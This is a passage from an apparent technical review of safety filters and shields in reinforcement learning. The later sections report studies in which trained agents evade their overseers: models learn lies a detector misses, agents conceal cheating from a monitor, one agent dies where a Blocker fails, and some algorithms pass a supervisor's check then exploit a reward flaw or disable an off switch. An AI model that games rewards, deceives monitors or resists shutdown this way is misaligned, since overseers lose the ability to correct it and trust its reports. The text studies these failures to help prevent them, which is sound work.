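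Khattar and colleagues did so with the robot, fitting one pair of weights for safety and progress to each flawed verifier. In the human-safety tasks that had gone wrong at large N, the new weights raised safe completion from 34 to 43 episodes out of 50 and cut those with violations from six to two, compared with softmax selection under the original weights. The results over the whole benchmark were mixed:

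| Verifier error | Safe completion, original → fitted weights | Violations, original → fitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Position errors | 45.5% → 47.7% | 8.5% → 9.2% |
| Response too weak | 54.2% → 48.8% | 3.2% → 5.1% |
| Response too strong | 52.3% → 53.9% | 5.4% → 4.4% |

For the two response errors, the weights were fitted on only three cases and tested on the other 57, so they may not have suited the wider range of tasks. The new weights also made the selection sharper or softer, which could explain some of the changes. The increase in violations under position errors can be explained without either of these, since the weights there were fitted on all 60 test cases. The verifier's safety predictions were so noisy that ignoring them gave the highest average reward, so calibration set the safety weight to zero and removed the safety score from the ranking.

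## Training a policy with the filter in place

So far, the base policy has been fixed. Reinforcement learning changes it, and a filter can prevent accidents during training. However, the filter also removes the experience that would have taught the policy to avoid the blocked actions.

### Masking, resampling and replacement

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes shields that act before or after the policy chooses an action. A pre-shield masks the unsafe actions, so the policy can choose only among the rest. A post-shield lets the policy choose any action, but replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one, such as braking. A system can also reject an unsafe choice and draw again.

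Suppose a policy gives each of four actions a probability of 25%, and the filter blocks action 3. Masking raises the other three to about 33% each. Resampling does the same, for the reason given earlier for whole answers. If the filter replaces action 3 with action 1, the probabilities become 50%, 25%, 0% and 25%. Masking needs a list of all possible actions, so it suits board games and token generation. Resampling and replacement also work for continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel.

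### The gradient of a filtered policy

Many training methods use a policy gradient. They draw an action a in state s, observe the return G (the total reward that follows), and move the policy's parameters in the direction

G · ∇ log π(a|s).

The term ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction that makes action a more likely in state s. On average, policy-gradient updates follow the gradient of the expected return, but only if the actions are sampled from π.

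With a mask, they come from π_A(a|s) = π(a|s)/Z(s), where Z(s) is the total probability of the allowed actions in state s. Taking the logarithm and differentiating gives

∇ log π_A(a|s) = ∇ log π(a|s) − ∇ log Z(s).

Since ∇π = π ∇ log π, the last term is an average over the allowed actions:

∇ log Z(s) = Σ ∇π(b|s) / Z(s) = Σ π_A(b|s) ∇ log π(b|s).

The correct log-probability gradient for a filtered policy is the ordinary one minus its average under the filtered policy. Without a filter, this average is zero because the probabilities sum to one.

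Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, work through the four-action case. All four actions start with equal scores, the policy draws action 1, and the return is 1. The scores then change in these proportions:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Action 3 masked | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

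The mask replaces the score of action 3 with a large negative constant, so the update cannot change the original score. Huang and Ontañón prove that the masked update is a valid policy gradient for the masked policy.

A common mistake is to sample through the filter but update as if it were absent. This adds an error of G · ∇ log Z(s). In the example, ∇ log Z(s) is (0.08, 0.08, −0.25, 0.08). If every allowed action returns 1, the correct updates average to zero because no allowed action is better than another, but the mistaken updates lower the score of action 3 by 0.25 on average. If every allowed action returns −1, they raise it by 0.25, so the policy proposes the blocked action more often even though the filter never lets that action run.

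Many algorithms subtract an average return from G before updating. If this is the average for allowed actions in the same state, the error cancels on average. Some methods for language models subtract one average for the whole answer, which leaves an error at each token of

(expected return given the text so far − average return) · ∇ log Z(s).

In an answer that is going worse than average, the mistaken update therefore makes forbidden tokens more likely.

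Replacement needs a different rule. When the policy proposes action 3 and the shield carries out action 1, we can treat the shield as part of the environment, and the ordinary gradient is correct as long as the training program records the proposed action. If it records the executed action instead, and all returns are 1, the updates raise the score of action 1 and lower that of action 3 by 0.25 each on average, although neither change improves the return. Even correct updates do not train the policy to stop proposing action 3 if the replacement earns just as much.

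### Sampling masks in language-model training

Language-model developers face this problem when they use top-p or top-k truncation during training. Truncation removes unlikely tokens rather than unsafe ones, but it affects the gradient in the same way.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report for an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a method called Keep Sampling Mask. At each step, the sampler saves the set of tokens that remained after truncation as a mask, and the training program applies the same mask when it updates the policy. Truncation keeps extremely unlikely tokens from becoming training targets, but without the saved mask, the old policy that wrote the answers and the new policy in training would have different sets of possible tokens, which makes training unstable. The developers found that top-p sampling with the saved mask preserved language consistency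 during training.

The instability comes from reusing answers. DeepSeek's algorithm makes several updates from one batch, so it weights each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. If a mask keeps half of the probability at some step and the sampler records the rescaled probabilities, but the training program ignores the mask, the ratio is 0.5 before the policy has changed. Algorithms of this type usually limit how far the ratio can move, often to between 0.8 and 1.2. When an answer is worse than average, the algorithm stops lowering a token's probability once its ratio is below 0.8. The policy would therefore learn nothing from its bad answers at any step where the mask removed more than 20% of the probability. A typical top-p mask removes less than that, but a safety filter could remove nearly all of it on a harmful prompt.

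*Stale but Stable* (2026) reports that another reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, was also trained with the sampling mask reapplied. The paper's own experiments avoid the problem by turning truncation off, and the KL divergence between the sampler and the training program was then only about 0.001. Masks in language-model training go back at least to *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022), which took the top-p set from a regularly updated copy of the policy. A safety filter usually has to stay on, so the practical choice for a token-level filter is to save the mask and reuse it.

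### Removing the mask after training

A masked action's score gets no direct update, so the policy may not learn to avoid that action. Huang and Ontañón tested what happens when the mask is removed. They trained agents to gather resources in a simple strategy game, using a mask that blocked agents from choosing invalid units to command or attack. A return of 40 counted as solving the task, and a game lasted at most 200 steps. Except in the last column, the table gives average returns over four training runs.

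| Map size | Mask in training and testing | Best penalty for invalid actions, no mask | Mask removed for testing | Invalid unit choices per game after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 | 64 |
| 10 × 10 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 25.9 | 129 |
| 16 × 16 | 40.0 | 1.0 | 17.3 | 165 |
| 24 × 24 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 17.4 | 150 |

Huang and Ontañón point out that agents trained with a mask still behaved usefully after it was removed, and on larger maps did much better than agents trained with penalties for invalid actions. But an invalid action in this game only wastes a turn. If the mask had been blocking dangerous actions, the agent on the largest map would have attempted about 150 of them per game once the mask was removed.

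They also tested the mistaken update, which samples with the mask but updates without it. This error can be hard to detect from the final return, because the mistaken update reached a return of 38.5 on the largest map and did better than the correct update on the smallest, where the agent learned to collect extra resources from the far side. However, it took 49% of the training time to solve the task on the largest map, compared with 18% for the correct update, and the policy changed much more between updates.

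Letting the agent try bad actions and punishing it for them, the obvious alternative to a filter, can fail. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues explain why in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (March 2026). Suppose an agent has to walk down a corridor and then descend a staircase. Descending does nothing in the corridor, so training lowers its probability there. The network uses the same parameters for every state, so the probability also falls at the staircase, which the agent has not reached yet. When the agent gets there, it hardly ever tries to descend.

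Their theorem covers a softmax policy that starts with n equally likely actions. If the action is always worse than some valid one in the states the agent visits, and the network represents those states similarly to the staircase, then

π(descend | staircase) ≤ exp(−K)/n,

where K is the total suppression so far, which grows with every update until the agent reaches the staircase. In Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, the probability of descending at a staircase started at 2.3% and fell below 0.01% within 50 million frames. It stayed below 1% for more than 100 million. With a mask, it stayed between about 50% and 100%. Zabounidis and colleagues count an action as valid only if it is both possible and safe, so the result is relevant to safety training. An agent punished for a type of action that is usually dangerous may become unwilling to take it in the few situations where it is right.

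Masking prevents this suppression but does not train the network to recognise where an action is valid. To correct this, Zabounidis and colleagues trained the agent with the true mask and also had it predict that mask from its observations. One version gave extra weight to prediction errors that would change the agent's behaviour most. The table shows returns in Craftax for their largest network. An agent trained without any mask scored 43.9.

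| Training | Tested with the true mask | Tested with a predicted mask |
|---|---|---|
| Mask only | 45.6 | −0.9 |
| Mask and ordinary prediction | 45.0 | 21.2 |
| Mask and weighted prediction | 48.8 | 43.2 |

The collapse to −0.9 is not directly comparable to the seemingly milder losses in the strategy game, because the tests differed. Huang and Ontañón removed the mask and allowed every action. Zabounidis and colleagues replaced the mask with a predicted one. Their mask-only agent had not been trained to predict masks, so its mask may also have blocked actions it needed. In both cases, a builder who trains with a mask should plan to keep it or train a replacement.

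### When a filter costs nothing

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect safety filter need not reduce how well an agent can perform, though people often assume that safety filters must.

Their definition of safety looks ahead. A car that is going too fast to stop before a wall has not crashed yet, but it can no longer avoid crashing. The safe set is the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever with certainty. An action is safe if every possible next state is in that set. A perfect filter then does two things:

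- It replaces every unsafe action with a safe one.
- It leaves every safe action unchanged, which makes it the least restrictive filter that prevents all failures.

By the theorem, an agent trained behind such a filter never fails during training. Any learning algorithm that converges in ordinary environments of this type also converges with the filter in place. If the trained policy comes within ε of the best possible return behind the filter, the policy and filter together come within ε of the best return any safe policy could earn.

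The best return behind the filter equals the best return of any safe policy. This is because a policy that takes only safe actions passes through the filter unchanged, so its return stays the same. And whatever a policy proposes behind the filter, the executed actions are safe, so the policy and filter together form a safe policy. Convergence follows because a fixed filter can be treated as part of the environment, so the algorithm learns as usual.

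Each kind of classifier error invalidates a different part of this result. If the filter misses an unsafe action, the agent can fail. If it wrongly rejects the only action that leads to a return of 10, and the best remaining action leads to 8, training cannot raise the agent's return above 8. The theorem also requires that the agent start in the safe set and use the same filter after training, and that the filter and the environment not change over time. If every action carries some small risk of disaster, the safe set is empty and the theorem does not apply. The theorem also does not establish how quickly the agent will learn.

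Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of safety tasks. In one task the car had to reach a goal without hitting pillars or walls, and in the other it had to drive fast around a circle inside a walled square. Both filters used a backup policy trained to keep the car safe. The value-based filter used a neural network to estimate whether a proposed action was safe. The rollout-based filter simulated the action, followed by the backup policy, and allowed the action only if the car reached a known safe state, such as a complete stop, within a fixed time.

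The rollout-based filter had no violations in five training runs on each task. The value-based filter had some, but fewer than two methods without a filter, because its network made errors. Policies trained with either filter matched or exceeded the returns of the unfiltered methods. In the circle task, the agent learned faster and reached a higher return with the rollout-based filter than with the other methods, probably because it wasted less time on crashes.

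These results support the theorem's practical implication that training should use the most permissive safe filter available. But the rollout-based filter depended on an accurate simulator and a state known to be safe. An agent that has sent an email or deleted a file may have no safe state comparable to a stopped car.

### Learned safety critics

When there is no simulator to check each action, a builder can train a safety critic, a network that estimates the probability of future failure after an action. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, call their version SQRL. It keeps the policy's relative odds among actions that the critic considers safe enough:

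π̄(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) if Q_safe(s,a) ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise.

The critic learns from one step of experience at a time. Its target is 1 in a failed state. In any other state, the target is the critic's average estimate for the next state and action, multiplied by a discount factor γ slightly below 1. Q_safe resembles one minus the future-safety value, except that it discounts distant failures and assumes that the filtered policy chooses the later actions. If it assumed that the base policy chose them, a cautious action could look dangerous merely because the base policy would do something reckless afterwards.

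SQRL first trains the critic where failures are tolerable, such as in a simulation, and then uses it to filter actions in a harder task. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy in the second phase stays within the risk limit, under four assumptions:

- The critic's estimates are exact.
- Any action that can lead directly to a failed state does so with a probability above ε.
- The first phase covers all the states and actions that come up in the second.
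- Every safe state has an action that can lead to another safe state.

They did not make these assumptions in their experiments, and the first and third are especially unrealistic for a neural network facing a new task. The guarantee also covers only the discounted probability of failure. With a discount factor of 0.9, a failure that is certain to happen in 50 steps counts as a risk of about 0.5%.

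SQRL still made learning safer. A simulated four-legged robot learning to run faster fell about 5% of the time, a third as often as one without the critic. In a navigation task with lava pits, the agent fell in 1% of the time. A robot hand rotating a cube dropped it less often with SQRL than with any other method, though an unfiltered agent performed the task better. Raising the threshold ε from 0.05 to 0.2 led the navigating agent to take the short path between the pits instead of going around them.

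Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, tried to make the critic's errors less dangerous by training it to overestimate risk. Training fits the critic to the observed failures, but also raises its estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the recorded data. An action therefore looks risky if the policy favours it but the data contain little evidence about it.

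In principle, the agent redraws until an action's estimated risk is below a threshold. In practice, the system draws 100 actions and picks the one with the lowest estimated risk among those that pass, or the lowest overall if none pass. Both cases select the lowest of the 100, so the threshold doesn't affect the choice. This is best-of-100 sampling by predicted risk, with the usual bias towards the most cautious actions.

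Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the failure rate after each update is at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C / (1 − γ)².

Here χ is the chosen limit on failures, ζ is the sampling error in measuring the current rate, and Δ is the critic's average overestimate. δ is the limit on the KL divergence between successive policies, and ε_C is the average change in risk from letting the new policy choose one action, taken at the state where that change is largest. The bound can be very loose. If γ is 0.99 and δ is 0.01, the last term is about 1,400 times ε_C, so it exceeds 1 unless ε_C is below 0.0007. When it exceeds 1, the bound is informative only if the overestimate is large enough or the updates are made much smaller.

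In tests with simulated robots and vehicles, the method reduced failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods, with similar or better task performance. Failures still occurred when the limit was zero, mostly early in training, because the critic starts with no knowledge of the environment and learns about danger only after something goes wrong. A learned critic can therefore reduce accidents, but it can't prevent the first ones unless the builder has earlier data or a safe place to collect data.

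### Shields that calculate risk

Another approach is to calculate the risk from an explicit model of the environment. Pranger and Könighofer's software, released in June 2026, takes a model with known transition probabilities and computes the chance of reaching an unsafe state after each action. In one of their examples, the pre-shield blocks any action with more than a 5% chance of leading to an unsafe state within 15 steps. If no action in a state meets the limit, the pre-shield allows only the least risky ones.

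This calculation assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible after the current action, which is optimistic if the agent then takes another risk. Suppose an action has a 5% chance of causing an accident and otherwise returns the agent to complete safety. The shield allows this action every time, and after 20 repetitions the chance of at least one accident is 64%. SQRL's critic would count some of that future risk because it predicts what the filtered policy will do.

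The calculation also requires the transition probabilities, which builders often don't know. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, August 2026) assumes only that the builder knows which transitions are possible. Its method estimates the probabilities while the agent learns and updates the shield as data accumulate. Some of the estimators produce a range instead of a single number. If an action's risk lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower figure and allows it.

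A robust shield can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would show an action to be safe. Suppose the builder estimates a range for the action's accident risk using Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, and accepts a 0.1% chance that the range is wrong. If the observed accident rate is 10%, about 380 trials are needed before the top of the range falls to 20%. The shield blocks the action until then, so the trials have to be collected another way. An optimistic shield allows the trials but also allows more accidents early on. Brorholt and colleagues' shield is also memoryless, so it doesn't account for the risks that the agent has already taken.

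### Training on the outputs a filter would reject

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) presents RePULSe, a method that looks for bad outputs during training and makes them less likely. The methods above instead keep the policy away from bad actions.

Ordinary reinforcement learning becomes less effective against bad outputs as they become rarer. If a model produces a certain type of harmful answer once in a million attempts, a batch of 1,000 answers has only a 0.1% chance of containing one. In nearly every batch, training then has no direct effect on it. RePULSe instead samples from

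σ(y) ∝ π(y) · exp(−β r(y)),

where r is the reward and β is positive. This is a tilted distribution that favours bad outputs instead of good ones. For example, if 0.1% of outputs have a reward 10 points below the rest and β is 1, these outputs make up about 96% of σ.

Sampling from σ by reweighting the model's own answers would not help much, because 16 draws would include one of these outputs only 1.6% of the time. Zhao and colleagues therefore train a second language model to produce low-reward outputs, and reweight its samples to approximate σ. The main model's update is

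(ordinary reinforcement learning update) − α · E_σ[∇ log π(y)],

where α sets how strongly training suppresses the bad outputs. In the four-action example, if σ selects action 3 every time, the extra term changes the scores by α times (0.25, 0.25, −0.75, 0.25). A mask would leave the score of action 3 unchanged.

In a first test, a small model completed the phrase "This man is a" with at most two tokens, so the researchers could calculate the probability of offensive completions exactly. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly at first but then made little progress. RePULSe eventually reduced it much further, with almost the same average reward.

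The main tests used language models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters and a mixture of ordinary and adversarial prompts. All methods used the same number of samples, so RePULSe made half as many updates to the main model. It still achieved a better trade-off between average reward and bad outputs, though for the smaller model only when bad outputs were already rare. It also seemed to make the models more resistant to an automated attack that adds a misleading string to the prompt, but this test used only ten prompts.

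These results call for caution because the same reward model supplied the training signal and decided which outputs counted as bad, so they do not cover harms that it scores incorrectly. The answers were also short, with at most 100 tokens. When Zhao and colleagues weakened the penalty for moving away from the original model, training took longer to converge, and ordinary methods with twice as many updates to the main model did far better than RePULSe. They also warn that the second model is in some sense trained to be harmful, which would be dangerous if someone stole a capable version.

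RePULSe reduces the chance that a model generates a harmful answer but doesn't block the ones it still generates, so a builder may still want a filter. If training reduced the unsafe share of answers in the earlier worked example from 2% to 0.2%, the same classifier would reduce it further, to about 0.02%. This assumes that the remaining unsafe answers are no harder to detect, which may be false if the classifier also supplied the training signal.

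## When the learning agent adapts to the filter

Builders usually measure a classifier's miss rate before training starts. The miss rate is an average over the unsafe outputs a policy produces, and training changes which ones it produces. If the classifier wrongly accepts an unsafe output that earns a high reward, training makes the policy generate that output more often. Ranking samples from a fixed base policy can also select such outputs, but it doesn't make the policy generate more of them. The perfect-filter theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes a filter with no misses.

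### How the miss rate drifts

The base policy from the first worked example gives safe answers 98% of the time and unsafe ones 2%. Suppose nine in ten unsafe answers are blatant and the classifier always catches them, while the rest are subtle and it always accepts them. The miss rate is then 10%, as before. For simplicity, assume the classifier never rejects a safe answer.

A safe answer gets a reward of 1. An unsafe answer gets 2 if the classifier accepts it, perhaps because users find it more helpful, and 0 if the classifier rejects it. The classifier stays fixed, while each training update multiplies every answer's probability by exp(0.5 × reward) and then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1.

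| Updates | Unsafe share of accepted answers | Miss rate | Answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20% | 10% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 0.55% | 45% | 0.67% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 86% | 0.24% |
| 8 | 10% | 99.7% | 0.03% |
| 12 | 45% | 99.99% | 0.002% |
| 16 | 86% | practically 100% | practically 0 |

By the eighth update, accepted answers are about 50 times as likely to be unsafe as they were at the start, but the classifier rejects only one-sixtieth as many answers. A builder who watched only the rejections would think the policy was getting safer. Starting with a tenth as many subtle answers would delay the same growth by only 4.6 updates.

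A rising miss rate doesn't always mean more harm. If subtle unsafe answers received a reward of 1, the same as safe ones, their share would stay at 0.20%. The miss rate would still approach 100%, because the blatant unsafe answers would disappear, leaving only unsafe answers the classifier can't catch. The harm grows in this example because the missed answers receive a higher reward than the safe ones.

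Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, uses a continuous version of the same update to study agents that can cheat on their tasks. "Concealed" cheating here means any cheating that the monitor detects less often than overt cheating, whatever the reason. Undetected cheating earns 1, like a solved task, and detected cheating earns nothing. If the monitor detects overt cheating with probability d_O and concealed cheating with probability d_K, and concealment has an extra cost c, concealed cheating pays more than overt cheating when

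d_O − d_K > c.

In Hochberg's main example, the monitor detects 90% of overt cheating and 10% of concealed cheating. After small deductions, the reward is 0.95 for honest work on a solvable task, 0.87 for concealed cheating and 0.09 for overt cheating. The penalty therefore makes the agent return to honest work on the 70% of tasks that have a solution. On the other 30%, honest work earns no reward, so the agent switches to concealed cheating. The share of episodes that the monitor flags falls from 29% to 3%, although the agent still cheats in 30% of them. To stop this, the monitor would have to catch more than 97% of concealed cheating.

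These numbers are illustrative, and real training may take much longer to find a rare behaviour. Hochberg also simulated a small neural network trained by ordinary gradient ascent. Concealed cheating took over after about 270 updates when it started at 1% of actions, and after about 2,150 when it started at 0.3%. At 0.1%, it took over after 6,800 updates in one run but had not done so after 20,000 in two others. With Adam, a widely used training algorithm, it took over from 0.1% after about 275 updates.

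### The Road Runner blocker

An early example of this drift comes from an Atari game. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested whether human oversight could let an agent learn without taking a single catastrophic action. A person watched the agent play for about four and a half hours, blocked any catastrophic action and substituted a safe one. The researchers then trained an image classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions and take over the oversight. The agent also received a penalty for each blocked action.

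In Pong and Space Invaders, the catastrophes were easy to recognise, and the Blocker prevented all of them. In Road Runner, the researchers counted any death on the first level as a catastrophe. But a flaw in the game lets an agent that dies at the right moment replay part of the first level, where it can earn more points than on the harder second level.

An early version of the Road Runner Blocker learned from 20,000 labelled frames. Deaths were rare at first, but after 16 million frames of training, the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The agent had found an unusual position on the screen where the Blocker failed to detect the danger, and it earned extra points by dying there. Finding this position didn't require the agent to have any concept of the Blocker. Saunders and colleagues describe its exploration as a random search for the classifier's mistakes.

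The death rate had also spiked a few times earlier in the run. Reward was low during those spikes, and they soon passed. The Blocker therefore had several weaknesses, but only the one that increased the agent's reward led to a lasting rise in deaths.

The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels and retrained the Blocker. This reduced the average death rate from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, compared with 0.005 without oversight. At the new rate, there would still be about 1,600 deaths over another 16 million frames.

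A classifier can also reliably stop an agent that has learned to seek out catastrophes. In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen. Saunders and colleagues tested the Pong Blocker on an agent they had rewarded for doing that, and the Blocker stopped every attempt. The Blocker probably had no mistakes for the agent to find because the rule was so simple.

### Language models trained against a lie detector

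Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied the same problem in language models in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They built a set of 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. A lie detector read the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B and influenced which answer the simulated human raters preferred. An undetected lie earned a reward of 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1, almost the same as in the worked example.

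The result depended on the training method. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model generates its own answers and learns from their scores, the share of deceptive answers after training changed sharply when the detector caught about 70% to 75% of lies. Below that level, it was more than 85%. With DPO, which learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, it stayed under 25% at realistic detection rates. Cundy and Gleave think this is because DPO gives the model no feedback on its own attempts.

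In one GRPO run, the detector caught 57% of lies in the original data. After training, 93% of the model's answers were lies, and the detector missed nearly all of them because they scored below its threshold. Many of these lies still scored higher than truthful answers, so a stricter threshold would have caught them, though with more false alarms. In another GRPO run, where the detector caught 95% of lies, only 8% of the trained model's answers were deceptive.

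The second result is encouraging, but it may depend on a weakness in the training set-up. GRPO used a reward model, and Cundy and Gleave suggest that this model was trained on too few undetected lies to learn that they earn high rewards. When they used a more accurate reward model, the policy generally lied more at the same detection rate. A larger reward model might also learn to reward undetected lies from fewer examples.

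Penalties from a classifier can still reduce bad behaviour overall. Hochberg reanalysed 266 published training runs in which coding models earned reward for passing a visible test and, in runs with a penalty, lost reward when a deception detector responded to their output. If a model passed the visible test much more often than it passed all the tests, including hidden ones, that suggests it wrote code to satisfy only the visible test. The gap between the two pass rates exceeded 30 percentage points in 21 of 29 runs with no penalty, but in only 13 of 90 runs with the strongest penalty. However, a low detector score was not good evidence of honest code, because 75 of the 119 runs with low scores had a gap of more than 10 points.

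### The learned policy and the executed policy

Whether an agent learns to get around a filter depends partly on the learning algorithm. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study this with an extension of the Markov decision process. The modified-action Markov decision process adds a rule

P_A(a | π, s),

the probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent has policy π. They call π the virtual policy, meaning the policy as learned, and P_A the empirical policy, meaning the policy as executed. Masking is a simple case, but the rule can also depend on the whole policy, for example when a supervisor inspects the agent's network before letting it act.

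Without modifications, the common learning objectives all lead to an optimal policy. With modifications, they can lead to different ones.

**Q-learning** estimates the value of each action in each state, written Q(s,a). Its estimates aim to satisfy

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ · E[max Q(s′,a′)],

where R is the reward, γ the discount factor and s′ the next state, and the maximum is over all next actions a′. P_A does not appear in this equation. The agent learns what an action is worth from the times it was executed, and it assumes that it can freely choose the best action next. Langlois and Everitt prove that the solution is exactly the optimal policy for the same environment without modifications.

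**Sarsa** replaces the maximum with the value of one next action, so there are two ways to extend it to this setting:

- Virtual Sarsa draws the next action from the learned policy, π. P_A again drops out, and the solution is the same as for Q-learning.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the next action that is actually executed. Its values are the true values of the executed policy, so they account for later modifications. But the agent still chooses its current action as if nothing could modify it. In some environments this objective has no solution.

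**Direct reward maximisation** tries whole policies and keeps those that earn the most reward. Evolution strategies, which make random changes to a policy and keep the useful ones, work this way. The optimal policy accounts for every modification the filter makes, including any effect the policy has on the filter itself. A correctly calculated policy gradient also follows the return of the executed policy, so it should behave more like direct reward maximisation than like Q-learning.

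The proofs that Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa reach these solutions assume that the environment executes every action in every state infinitely often. Ordinary exploration, such as sometimes choosing a random action, doesn't guarantee this, because the filter may replace the random action too. If the filter always blocks an action, the agent never learns that action's value, and whether it keeps proposing the action can depend on its arbitrary initial estimate of that value.

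Langlois and Everitt tested four algorithms in a small environment where an agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one. In either task, the agent can complete it properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing the task earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 and 3. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a reward of −3. The environment reverses the agent's choice of task 10% of the time. The average rewards below follow from these rules.

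| Algorithm | Task chosen | Action in simulation | Action proposed in reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |
| Honest policy, for comparison | Real | Complete | Complete | 1.8 |

In all 100 training runs, each algorithm reached the policy shown. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa kept proposing the exploit even though the supervisor kept stopping them. Empirical Sarsa avoided the supervised task. Evolution strategies found a policy that passes the supervisor's check and then, in reality, exploits the flaw.

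Two other tests show that ignoring modifications can be good or bad. In the first, a supervisor could interrupt the agent unless it disabled its off switch. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled it. In the second, the agent could get a small reward by drinking whisky, but the whisky then made its movements partly random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, and the other two algorithms avoided it.

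A developer can sometimes choose which changes to an agent's actions the agent learns about, and this can determine whether it learns to work around a filter. If the training program records the proposed action instead of the executed one, Q-learning treats the change as part of the environment, and the agent learns to account for it. This works only if the change depends solely on the state and what the policy would do there.

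*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) corrects the diagram that Langlois and Everitt use to explain these incentives. Readers could take the original to mean that the agent sees how the filter will modify its action before it chooses. In the corrected version, the agent sees only the state, but its policy can still depend on how the filter works. Kenton and colleagues also question whether such diagrams reliably identify incentives, but the results above don't depend on the diagrams. Their account also implies that the policy usually adapts to the filter through training. Once training ends, the policy no longer responds to changes in the filter.

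### What a blind learner costs

An agent that is blind to the filter doesn't learn to work around it, but it also doesn't learn to stop proposing blocked actions. Suppose we change the worked example so that every unsafe answer is credited with the reward of 2 it would earn if accepted, even when the classifier rejects it. The probabilities of blatant and subtle unsafe answers then grow at the same rate.

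| After 12 updates | Learner that accounts for the filter | Blind learner |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 99.99% | 10% |
| Answers rejected | 0.002% | 80% |
| Unsafe answers returned, refusing after one rejection | 45% | 8.9% |
| Unsafe answers returned, redrawing until one passes | 45% | 45% |

The blind learner keeps the miss rate at its original value and triggers so many rejections that the builder is almost certain to notice the problem. Langlois and Everitt similarly consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable in their supervised task, because the constant interventions reveal the faulty reward. But if the system redraws after each rejection, the blind learner's users receive just as many unsafe answers as the other learner's users do, because both learners produce subtle unsafe answers and safe ones in the same ratio.

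An agent may keep proposing blocked actions even when it is penalized for them. After mastering Pong, the agent trained by Saunders and colleagues still attempted a catastrophe about once in 100 episodes. The attempts stopped only when the researchers turned learning off and made the agent always choose its most probable action. They attribute the continued attempts to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned from situations it no longer encounters. An agent trained with penalties but no Blocker kept causing catastrophes in all three games.

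### Retraining the classifier

The Road Runner experiment shows that retraining can help, and Saunders and colleagues suggest repeating the human oversight phase as the agent's behaviour changes. But retraining once may only delay the problem. Suppose the builder in the worked example retrains the classifier after eight updates so that it catches 90% of the subtle unsafe answers, but the remaining 10% always get through. The unsafe share of accepted answers falls from 10% to about 1%, then climbs back to 10% within five more updates. If the classifier caught 99% of them, the climb back would take about nine updates. As long as the unsafe answers it misses earn more reward than safe ones, the builder has to keep retraining it until the policy stops learning.

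New mistakes can also take a long time to find. In Pong, Saunders and colleagues needed about 120 labelled catastrophes. The untrained agent attempted one every 166 observations, and a person took 0.8 seconds to label each observation, so labelling took about four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one about every 100,000 observations. Collecting the same number of examples from that agent would have taken 110 days. They suggest asking for human labels only when the agent reaches unfamiliar or dangerous situations, or using agents that look for catastrophes early on.

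### Holding a classifier out of training

A builder can keep a held-out monitor, a second classifier that does not affect the rewards. In Hochberg's main example, the held-out monitor detects 60% of concealed cheating, while the training monitor detects 10%. At the end of training, the held-out monitor flags 18% of episodes and the training monitor flags 3%. An audit of about 50 episodes would probably reveal a gap this large.

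The comparison works only if the held-out monitor catches what the training monitor misses. If both have the same blind spots, they will agree even though the agent is still cheating. Hochberg notes that in one published experiment, language models trained against one detector also evaded some detectors not used in training. The held-out monitor should therefore rely on different evidence, such as the results of the agent's actions instead of its text. It also stops being independent once the builder uses it to choose which version of a policy to keep.

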